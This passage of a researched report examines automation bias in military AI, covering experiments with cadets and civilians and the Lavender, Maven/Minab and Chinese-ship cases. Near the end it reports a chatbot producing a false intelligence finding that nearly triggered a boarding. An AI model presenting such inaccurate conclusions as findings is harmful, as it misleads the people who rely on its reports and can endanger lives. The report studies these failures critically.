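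Such reforms did not remove the risk. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, of the same class as the Vincennes, misidentified a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and shot it down. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy considered the accident preventable, despite the constant threat of missiles and drones. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also describes a near miss with a second jet and attributes the events to many problems, some systemic. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. That is far longer than either Patriot crew had, so lack of time cannot explain the whole delay.

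## Testing soldiers and civilians on machine advice, 2022–2026

Researchers cannot calculate an error rate from the combat record of Patriot and Aegis. In an experiment, they decide when the machine is wrong and can count how often people reject its advice. From 2022, several researchers ran such experiments with simulated military decisions, and in 2025 one team tested future army officers.

### Nine thousand people and an unfamiliar aircraft

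In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, China and Russia (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's.

People did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had ten or seven seconds to answer. In most of these ten rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the rest, they received no advice and could not answer again. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still going through it.

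The advice was random, so it was right only about half the time, even when the adviser was supposedly well tested. The participants had no way of knowing this. They changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a person about half the time, and few people would switch when the adviser agrees with them, so the participants probably switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

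Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how reliance varied with people's background in AI, which they measured with an index combining a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience. Their statistical model predicts that people at the bottom of the index switch after AI advice in 20 per cent of rounds. The rate rises to 25 per cent as background increases, then falls to 16 per cent at the top. For familiarity alone, the figures are 19, 29 and 22 per cent. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. On their reading, people with no background are wary of AI, people with some rely on it too much, and people with a lot are better balanced.

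The switching rates alone cannot establish this, because they count helpful and harmful switches together. A rise from 20 to 25 per cent shows more reliance, but not whether 20 was too low or 25 too high. A more useful analysis in the appendix covers people who had done poorly during practice and separates switches that corrected a mistake from those that introduced one. The share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as background in AI increased.

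There is also less evidence for the fall at the highest index scores than for the rise before it. The published equation gives 16 per cent only for a score of 1.0, but the highest score in the descriptive table is 0.86. At that score the equation gives about 19 per cent, close to the rate for people with no background. The equation also puts the peak at about 0.42, well above the average score of 0.23, so most of the sample was still on the rising part of the curve. The unadjusted rates peak nearer the average and then decline, so the fall does not come only from the equation. But very few respondents knew a great deal about AI, and only 25 of the 9,016 answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

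An army that gives its officers a one-hour briefing on AI should therefore not assume that the briefing has made them more careful. It may have moved them from the bottom of the curve towards the middle. The experiment cannot confirm either effect, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already had different backgrounds and did not teach them anything.

People who had got every practice round wrong also switched their answers more often after AI advice, doing so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score.

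### The cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at the US Military Academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The average age in both groups was about 22.

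To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the easier rounds with AI advice. In these rounds, people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer from a guide to its features, so anyone who switched to a wrong answer had made a commission error despite the available evidence. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers counted sound advice as rejected at nearly the same rate in both groups, 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians.

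The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. Over all rounds, they switched 8.5 per cent of the time for a well-tested source and 4.6 per cent for one still in training. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets. (These rates come from the article's text. Its tables give roughly double the overall rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, and the article does not explain why. Cadets switched much less often on either count.)

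Kahn and colleagues see this as justified confidence, meaning trust that matches a system's actual accuracy. The cadets responded sensibly to what the researchers had told them, but in this experiment the description of the system was unrelated to whether its advice was right. In service, the value of such a description depends on who tested the system and whether the results reach the operator. Patriot's test results did not reach its operators before 2003.

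### What the percentages count

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because the denominator seems to include the trials in which the advice was right. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in about four rounds out of nine, which makes roughly 524 trials, close to the published total of 516. The same calculation for the civilians gives 1,560, against a published total of 1,592. The published totals therefore appear to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was wrong in only about half of those.

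| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Trials with wrong advice, if these were half | 796 | 258 |
| Wrong advice followed | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all the trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice | 18.0% | 7.8% |
| Rate in the researchers' statistical model | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The model covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups, such as age and sex. It gives nearly the same rates as the simple division, which supports this reading of the denominator. So when the AI was wrong, it misled a cadet about one time in twelve and a civilian between one time in six and one in five. The cadets' rate is fairly uncertain because it rests on only 20 errors, and the model's 95 per cent confidence interval for it runs from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

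The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. The researchers probably counted everyone who did not switch, including those who already had the right answer. If sound advice also made up half of the trials, the cadets did not switch in 229 of 258 cases (89 per cent) and the civilians in 718 of 796 (90 per cent). Hostility to good advice is unlikely to explain rates that high. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from other reasons for keeping an answer.

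A rough adjustment shows how much this could matter. The cadets were right 77 per cent of the time in practice. If they did as well in the easier rounds, they already agreed with the AI in about 199 of the 258 trials with sound advice. The AI could have corrected them in the other 59, and they refused the correction in about 30, or half. The civilians were right 52 per cent of the time in practice. By the same reasoning, the AI could have corrected them in about 382 trials, and they refused in about 304, or 80 per cent.

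These estimates are sensitive to the assumptions, particularly for the cadets, where a few more or fewer trials would change the result substantially. They are not good evidence that cadets were less averse than civilians. But they do show that the groups could differ greatly despite their similar published percentages, so the experiment does not establish that the cadets' education left their algorithm aversion unchanged. A better measure would include only trials in which the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong.

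### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think education is a likely reason the cadets showed automation bias less often, but accept that they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and its responsible use, and it made humans and machines the theme of its 2024–25 academic year. The cadets knew much more about AI than the civilians did. Thirty-three of the 236 cadets (14 per cent) answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3 per cent of the full 2022 sample.

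But they were also much better at identifying aircraft. A score of 52 per cent on a question with two possible answers is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive tests. Some of the civilians' commission errors may therefore have been reasonable, because they deferred to the machine on a task they could not do themselves. If so, the result would reflect knowledge of aircraft more than attitudes to machines.

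The cadets still made fewer errors after the model adjusted for practice scores. Practice scores themselves had no significant effect, which counts against this explanation. But AI background had no significant effect either, so the model gives no direct support to the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. Five practice rounds and two quiz questions are crude measures, and part of the estimated effect of being at West Point may reflect differences they missed.

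The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries, and the published model does not adjust for nationality. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more widely used. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap hardly matters because the aircraft task had not changed, though they accept that it partly explains the cadets' greater exposure to AI. The cadets were also volunteers from a class whose director had asked for their help, and the 293 who did not complete the survey may have been less conscientious.

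The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the experiment. The researchers compared people who had chosen a military academy and spent time there with people who had not, and did not train anyone themselves. Horowitz was more careful, telling Defense One that the result suggests such training could be effective and that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

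The cadets in the experiment will join the Army as second lieutenants, and most have never had a commander's responsibility for approving an attack or answering for one. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants, officers from other services, and mid- and late-career officers. Experience could make them better at noticing a bad recommendation, or years of routine approvals could make them more likely to approve one out of habit.

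The experiment also could not measure omission errors, because participants could not revise their answers in the rounds without advice. A cadet who resists a wrong "enemy" label might still overlook an aircraft that the software has failed to mark. In the flight-simulator experiments of the 1990s, the training that reduced commission errors did not reduce omission errors, so the West Point result may not apply to them either.

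### Reversing a decision to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference than Kahn and colleagues did. Their participants, who were not recruited for military experience, played the operator of an armed drone. The researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike, and told them that letting an enemy go would also lead to civilian deaths.

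In each of 12 trials, a participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried and say how confident they were. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but it could not process the images at all, and it disagreed in half of the trials regardless of whether the participant was right.

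| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Identifications reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed after it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students deferred about as much to a projected robot as to a life-sized one in the room. Online, a machine that gave its verdicts in a text box persuaded people 65.1 per cent of the time, compared with 67.9 per cent for an animated humanoid that spoke and gestured. This matters for military software, which is much more like the text box.

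It is harder to say whether the participants trusted the robot too much. Once the symbols had gone, they had nothing to check their memory against, so the task hardly tests automation bias if that is defined as a failure to check available evidence. On average, they were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers. They rated the robot as intelligent, and the online group thought it was better at the task than they were, which gave them a reason to defer to it.

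Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty, but this would have been hard after 12 trials. A robot that disagrees half the time must be guessing if the participant is right more often than not and the robot's errors are unrelated to the participant's. A good robot, right 90 per cent of the time, would have disagreed with a typical student in about 32 per cent of trials, or about four of the 12, while the random robot disagreed in six. Nobody told the participants which answers were correct, so they had little chance of noticing the difference.

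The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison. People who are unsure of their memory might defer just as often to another person, as Horowitz and Kahn's participants did when the analyst was well tested. The experiments are good evidence that uncertain people will change a life-or-death judgment on a machine's advice, but they do not show that people do so because the adviser is a machine.

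Participants deferred to the robot less when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies, so its advice was more likely to stop them from firing than to make them fire. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. The result is mildly encouraging for the orchard example, where the dangerous recommendation is the one that permits fire. But the participants saw pictures of dead children beforehand, and an officer who approves dozens of missions a week does not see them before each shift, so the officer may be less reluctant.

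Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying targets, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise. Their 58 and 67 per cent are also not directly comparable with the 3.9 per cent for West Point. Holbrook's figures count only the trials in which the robot disagreed, whether it was right or wrong, while the West Point figure counts errors as a share of all the easier trials with AI advice. If the cadets were right at first in 77 per cent of the trials with wrong advice, the AI contradicted a correct answer about 199 times, and the cadets changed their answer 20 times, or about 10 per cent. That is still far lower than Holbrook's results. Better evidence, greater skill and military education are all possible reasons for the difference.

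### What serving officers have told researchers

More senior officers have mostly taken part in surveys about trust. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges using a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a hypothetical system to find out which ones change people's opinions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) applies this method to AI that would advise on strategic decisions. Lushenko found that the officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he describes varying nine attributes of military AI, covering how forces use it, what it achieves and who oversees it.

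These officers trusted AI selectively, which resembles the cadets' response to the adviser's testing. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier surveys by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which military respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding" of its proper use and oversight. None of these surveys gave respondents a wrong recommendation to catch, so they do not measure how often such officers would have followed one.

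Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, argues that officers may approve systems they do not trust, and calls this a serious problem. An officer might do this because she thinks a doubtful system is better than none, or that the decision to use it belongs to somebody else. A commander who learned from a questionnaire that her staff were sceptical of a program therefore could not conclude that they would stop its mistakes.

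Few experiments have studied serving personnel. Kahn and colleagues describe theirs as the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but their participants were students. In another experiment, fighter pilots controlled simulated drone swarms. Varying the types of drone might have helped the pilots keep trusting the reliable ones, but according to PsyPost, a psychology news site, it had no apparent effect on their attitudes or behaviour. The sample was small, and one of the researchers thought the scenario might not have given the pilots enough need to tell the drones apart. Staff officers who review target recommendations do a different job from pilots, and no published experiment seems to have measured their error rate.

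### What this means for training

The experiments make it plausible that training can reduce commission errors, but they do not show which kind of training does so, because the cadets had knowledge of AI, skill at the task and a military education. An army could separate these effects by randomly assigning cadets to a course on AI, extra practice at identifying aircraft, or neither, then testing them all in the same month. If the extra practice worked best, the army should spend more time teaching officers to judge targets without the software. That result would fit Hawley's argument that the supervisor of an automated weapon needs at least as much skill as the operator of a manual one.

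Any such test also has to count how often officers reject good advice. If half of the advice was wrong, officers who had merely become stubborn could look more accurate, but they would do badly with software that was right 95 per cent of the time.

In the West Point results, general attitudes to AI predicted behaviour poorly, even within one 12-minute session. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the civilians, yet they followed its mistakes less often. Net agreement that AI has many beneficial uses (the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed) was 87.7 for cadets and 72.5 for civilians. In the statistical model, a person's overall attitude to AI did not significantly predict whether wrong advice would mislead them. The belief that AI is more accurate than humans may have mattered, since on balance the cadets doubted it (−6.9) and the civilians accepted it (26.6).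 But the model combined all seven attitude questions into one score, so it could not isolate the effect of this belief.

Behaviour in an experiment is better evidence than an opinion, but the conditions still differed from combat. The cadets were rested and faced no consequences for mistakes. They made only ten decisions, and about half of the advice they received was wrong, so they never had the long run of successes that seems to teach people to stop checking, as officer D did.

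Participants in all three experiments with random advice also had to give their own answer before they saw the machine's. The experiments could therefore measure how often people abandon a view they have stated, but not how often they fail to form one. An officer whose screen already displays "clear" may never form her own judgment, and that may be the more common problem in a busy headquarters.

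## Machine-made target lists in Gaza and Iran, 2023–2026

Since 2023, officers in two wars have approved strikes from lists that software helped to compile. In Gaza, the Israeli army used a program called Lavender to rate people as likely militants. In Iran, US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, and American missiles destroyed a primary school on the first day of the war. Most public information about both cases comes from anonymous officials, so the errors are easier to establish than the reasons nobody stopped them.

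### From sensor data to a commander's approval

Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone footage using computer vision. Google withdrew in 2018 under pressure from its employees, and the software company Palantir took over, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that Maven now combines more than 150 sources of data.

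In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained the system in March 2026. The table combines Klare's article with Defense One's account of how American staffs choose targets.

| Stage | Who traditionally does it | What Maven adds |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possible targets | Intelligence analysts | Merges radar signals, images and intercepted communications, and compares them with military databases |
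| Ranking them | Planning staff | Sorts targets by type, such as missile batteries, and by importance |
| Choosing a weapon | A specialist called a weaponeer | Suggests a weapon, a unit to fire it and a direction of attack |
| Advising on the law | A lawyer | Nothing that either account mentions |
| Approving the strike | The commander | Shows the target and the suggested strike on one screen |
| Judging the result | Analysts | Reviews damage reports and produces a new list |

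In a hypothetical case, a satellite photographs a truck with a dish on a hilltop, and a vision model labels it a radar. An intercepted signal places a transmitter on the same hill, so Maven merges the two into one entry. The entry goes near the top of the list because the radar covers a route the bombers need. Maven suggests a nearby aircraft and a bomb for it to drop, and the commander selects the strike with a click.

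Maven also draws on military databases, which hold thousands of sites that analysts classified long ago. The evidence for the radar is a few hours old, but a building may be on the same list only because someone labeled it a barracks in 2012. An approving officer needs to know whether an entry is based on recent evidence or an old classification.

Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, does inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Defense One describes it as an add-on that helps the other components work together and does not itself recommend targets. A source in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* says its main task is to sift and summarise intelligence reports. The parts of Maven that merge data and assess damage are older than models like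 Claude, so the system could probably produce target lists without one.

Machine-made target lists appeal to militaries because they are fast to produce. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. A smaller staff has fewer chances to garble a message but also fewer people who might recognise a place or ask how old a picture is.

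Officers also cannot easily judge what the software has left off the list. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer, describes an exercise in which software monitoring hotel cameras lost track of a man who lowered his head and wore a simple disguise. The software gave that camera's pictures a lower priority, and an analyst found the man only by rewinding the footage and noticing his uneven walk. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias because the person never sees the alternatives. By this report's definitions, it can still lead to an omission error if the officer could have looked at the lower-priority pictures but did not because nothing prompted her to.

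### What officers said about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army's Lavender system scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one point marked as many as 37,000. Early in the war the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. After that, the officers said, it told staff to treat Lavender's choices almost as orders, with no need to examine the intelligence behind them. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the magazine's description of these reviewers as a "rubber stamp".

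The officers also said the army had set limits in advance on how many civilians a strike could kill. The limit was 15 or 20 for a strike on a junior militant and could exceed 100 for a senior commander.

The Israeli army denied much of this. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It said its information systems were tools for analysts, who had to check independently that each target met the army's definitions, and that it weighed the expected civilian harm separately for each target.

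In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong, but they do not say how long reviews took. Citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they instead attribute the results to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. The two accounts overlap, because the officers who spoke to +972 also described commanders deciding how high a score a person needed to become a target.

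Such a threshold can easily matter more than the review. In the table, which uses invented numbers, commanders lower the threshold to find more militants. This adds weaker cases to the list, so a larger share of it is wrong.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People marked | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrongly marked | 50 | 600 |
| Errors left after a quick review that catches 10% | 45 | 540 |
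| Errors left after a thorough review that catches 50% | 25 | 300 |

A thorough review of the long list leaves 300 people wrongly marked, while a hasty review of the short list leaves 45. An army would reduce these errors more by raising the threshold than by slowing down its reviewers, although it would then miss more real militants.

### Rubber-stamping under orders

Whether Lavender's reviewers showed automation bias depends largely on their orders, and the accounts disagree about what those were.

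If the six officers were right, the reviewers did what the army had told them to do. Officer A would be in the same position under a brigade order to approve every "clear" within ten seconds.

The army's denial defends its procedures but makes any reviewer who approved a target after 20 seconds look worse. If the rules required an independent check of every target, that reviewer was ignoring them, and automation bias becomes a more plausible explanation.

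On Kahn and colleagues' account, a reviewer might have approved the wrong person even with plenty of time, because her job would have been to confirm that the target met the standard her commanders had set. An innocent man with a high enough score would have met it.

A standing order can thus produce rubber-stamping even if nobody misjudges the machine. Commanders measure the error rate, decide they can accept it, and set a threshold and a pace. A reviewer who takes longer falls behind, and one who wants to reject a name needs a reason she has no time to find. She may approve the software's choices even if she thinks it is poor. Talbert similarly argues that doctrine, senior officers' expectations and the way an army evaluates its people determine whether judgment counts as a duty or a delay. He considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre.

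The commanders who wrote the orders may also have shown automation bias. They could accept a known error rate of 10 per cent without misjudging the software, since that is a decision about whose lives to risk. But the army's sample measured Lavender's accuracy only at the threshold in use when the army took the sample. If commanders later lowered the threshold and still counted on 90 per cent accuracy, they were relying on the program more than its accuracy warranted.

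Blaming orders can also excuse reviewers too much. An order to work quickly seldom forbids a second look, and a reviewer who has obeyed it for months may no longer want to take one. An army could separate the effect of orders from that of the reviewers' own habits by giving them ample time, ordering them to examine each case, and planting errors among the cases. Reviewers who then caught the errors had probably been held back by their earlier orders, while those who still approved them had a problem that new orders did not fix. Nobody has published such a test of Lavender's reviewers.

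### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. US intelligence had classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. On 28 February 2026 two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds.

The most detailed account of how this happened comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who spoke to reporters anonymously. The Los Angeles Times carried it on 21 September 2026. Several other outlets repeated it and credited it to Bloomberg, so their reports are not independent confirmation.

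The evidence that the site had changed was years old and fairly clear. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Commercial satellite images in the Los Angeles Times' account show separate walls and entrances, apparently finished by 2017. The school operated openly, and by 2018 the images show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games.

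In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a tool with no link to MIDB, the official database from which the military develops targets. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards and nobody corrected its entry. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its planned replacement, an automated system called MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB either. Outdated target data was already a problem in the mid-2010s, when some American data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

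In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told reporters that the demand left less time to settle the target list. The Minab site was entered into Maven under its old classification, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* (2026) cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, which show walls there in 2017 that a picture from 2019 should also have shown. The reported age may be approximate, or the pictures may have been too poor to make the school recognisable. Either way, they were far older than the 90 days that the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed in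 2015 for images used in a damage estimate. It is not publicly known whether anyone used them for that purpose or whether the limit still applied.

Two further checks might have caught the mistake. One is target vetting, an optional review of the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder could not establish whether it used this procedure. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said he could barely find people for it in 2017.

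The other check was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm, which included mapping where civilians were. The review was not compulsory but had become routine. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the specialist teams, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of that team looked at the Minab site. Officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

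### The death toll and the official findings

Sources disagree on how many people died. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the figures that the Minab prosecutor announced in early April. They include 73 male and 47 female pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) uses the same total but calls the school all-girls, which the prosecutor's list contradicts.

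| Source and date | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Defense One, March 2026 | 175 |
| Minab prosecutor, early April 2026 | 156, including 120 pupils |
| Klare, May 2026 | More than 170, mostly pupils |
| Los Angeles Times, 21 September 2026 | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
| O'Connor, 26 November 2026 | 156, including 120 children |

The lower figures are probably more reliable, because one of them includes a breakdown and the most recent reports are close to it. The difference between 120 and 123 children remains unexplained.

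A United Nations fact-finding mission is the only official body to have published findings. In September 2026 it found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The mission's report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026). Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that a White House spokeswoman dismissed the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

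The Pentagon's own report would be more useful for understanding the decision, because its investigators could question the staff. Officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (2026) reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold it until after the 3 November elections. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released it.

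### Maven's part in the strike

The outdated classification predated Maven's use in the war, and staff working from printed lists could have made the same mistake. In March 2026, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". The officials who described the inquiry in September still put much of the blame on old intelligence but added that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven.

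Some of the staff expected Maven to warn them about stale or inconsistent information. If they took the lack of a warning as a sign that the data were sound, they made an omission error, much like waiting for the light to flash in the orchard example. Evidence against the classification was available, since the site had visible playground markings and its use as a school was not secret. But an officer could not have found the analyst's note in the database she was supposed to use.

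The officials did not know why people had this expectation. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but said that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms. This resembles the practical drift that Snook found over northern Iraq. The staff may have assumed that the software was checking the data, while its makers assumed that the staff were doing so.

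The published accounts do not establish how high Maven ranked the site, whether the screen showed how old the classification was, or how long anyone spent reviewing it. CBS News could not verify whether Claude played any part. It is also unclear what instructions the reviewers had, so they may have been keeping to a timetable as much as trusting a program.

Maven probably removed an opportunity to notice the mistake. In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and assessing how each one fitted the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. Staff might still have missed the school if they had spent hours on the work, but they had very little chance of spotting it in several minutes.

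Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm had often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. He was more concerned about whether anyone checks the results afterwards than about whether a person or a machine decides.

Palantir has since changed the software. According to an unnamed person familiar with the work, cited by the Los Angeles Times, Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or reasons to rule it out. It has already caught some anomalies. This is a sensible response to Minab, and it gives staff the warning that some of them thought they already had. But judging how well it works would also require knowing how many bad targets it missed and how many sound ones it flagged. Maven also cannot use a note stored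 in a tool it isn't connected to. And once staff know that it looks for stale data, they have more reason than before to assume that an unflagged target is sound.

### How much time a review allows

Early in the Iran war, the retired US admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the military was processing "roughly a thousand potential targets a day". At that rate, one officer approving targets around the clock would have about 86 seconds for each.

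Central Command presumably used more than one officer, but the number is not public, so the staffing in the table is invented. Twenty officers on 12-hour shifts would work a total of 240 hours, or 14.4 minutes per target. The last row uses the White House's count of 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, an average of 342 a day.

| Invented staffing | Targets a day | Time for each target |
|---|---|---|
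| One officer for 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| Twenty officers for 12 hours each | 1,000 | 14.4 minutes |
| The same twenty, divided among four specialisms that must each see every target | 1,000 | 3.6 minutes per specialist |
| Twenty officers for 12 hours each | 342 | 42 minutes |

Fourteen minutes is probably too short for everything a reviewer would have to do. Suppose she needs two minutes to find out when somebody last confirmed the classification, six to compare a recent image with the old one, eight to search other intelligence databases for notes, four to look for schools and clinics on public maps, and five to record her reasons or send a query. With these invented times, a check takes 25 minutes. Twenty officers could complete 576 checks in a day, and checking all 1,000 would take 35 officers.

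It could also sort the targets first by the age of their latest images, which does not require AI. If 200 of the 1,000 had no image from the past 90 days, full checks on those would take 5,000 minutes, leaving the twenty officers almost 12 minutes for each of the others. Minab would have been among the 200 if the database recorded the age of its images.

The 86-second figure also describes the first day poorly, because officers can review a fixed site long before a war starts. If the same twenty officers had worked on the 1,000 opening targets for ten days, they would have had 144 minutes for each. Unlike a Patriot crew, which had to decide quickly because a missile might be approaching, they were short of time on fixed sites mainly because somebody had set a deadline.

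Commanders wanted the deadline so that they could paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond. Klare quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, on the value of deciding faster than the enemy can react. This is a good reason to strike many targets at once, but a weaker one for leaving any particular building unchecked, because a building can still be struck the next day. Speed also achieved less than its advocates expected. By July, according to O'Connor, Cooper had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war continued. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory.

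More time alone would not have been enough. The West Point cadets could catch wrong advice because the picture in front of them contained the answer. A reviewer at Central Command who spent an hour with only the database entry would have had no way to check the label "Revolutionary Guard facility". She needed evidence from outside the database and enough authority to take a site off the list without proving that it was a school.

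### The report on the Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that false intelligence had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. According to Ynet's summary, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and produced the false finding that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

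Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the report was wrong about the cargo. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

Four people described the preparations to CNN, but all were anonymous and may have relied on the same information. The Pentagon did not respond to requests for comment. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* (2026) and Ynet both rely on CNN and add no independent confirmation. That the incident "almost started a war" is one source's opinion, and China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest.

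Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. The label may fit the analyst, who seems to have passed on the chatbot's conclusion without checking it properly. But Keating acknowledges that no outsider knows exactly how the analyst used the software, and whether the label fits also depends on what other evidence was available. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that bad analysts had always failed to question their sources, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the information came from.

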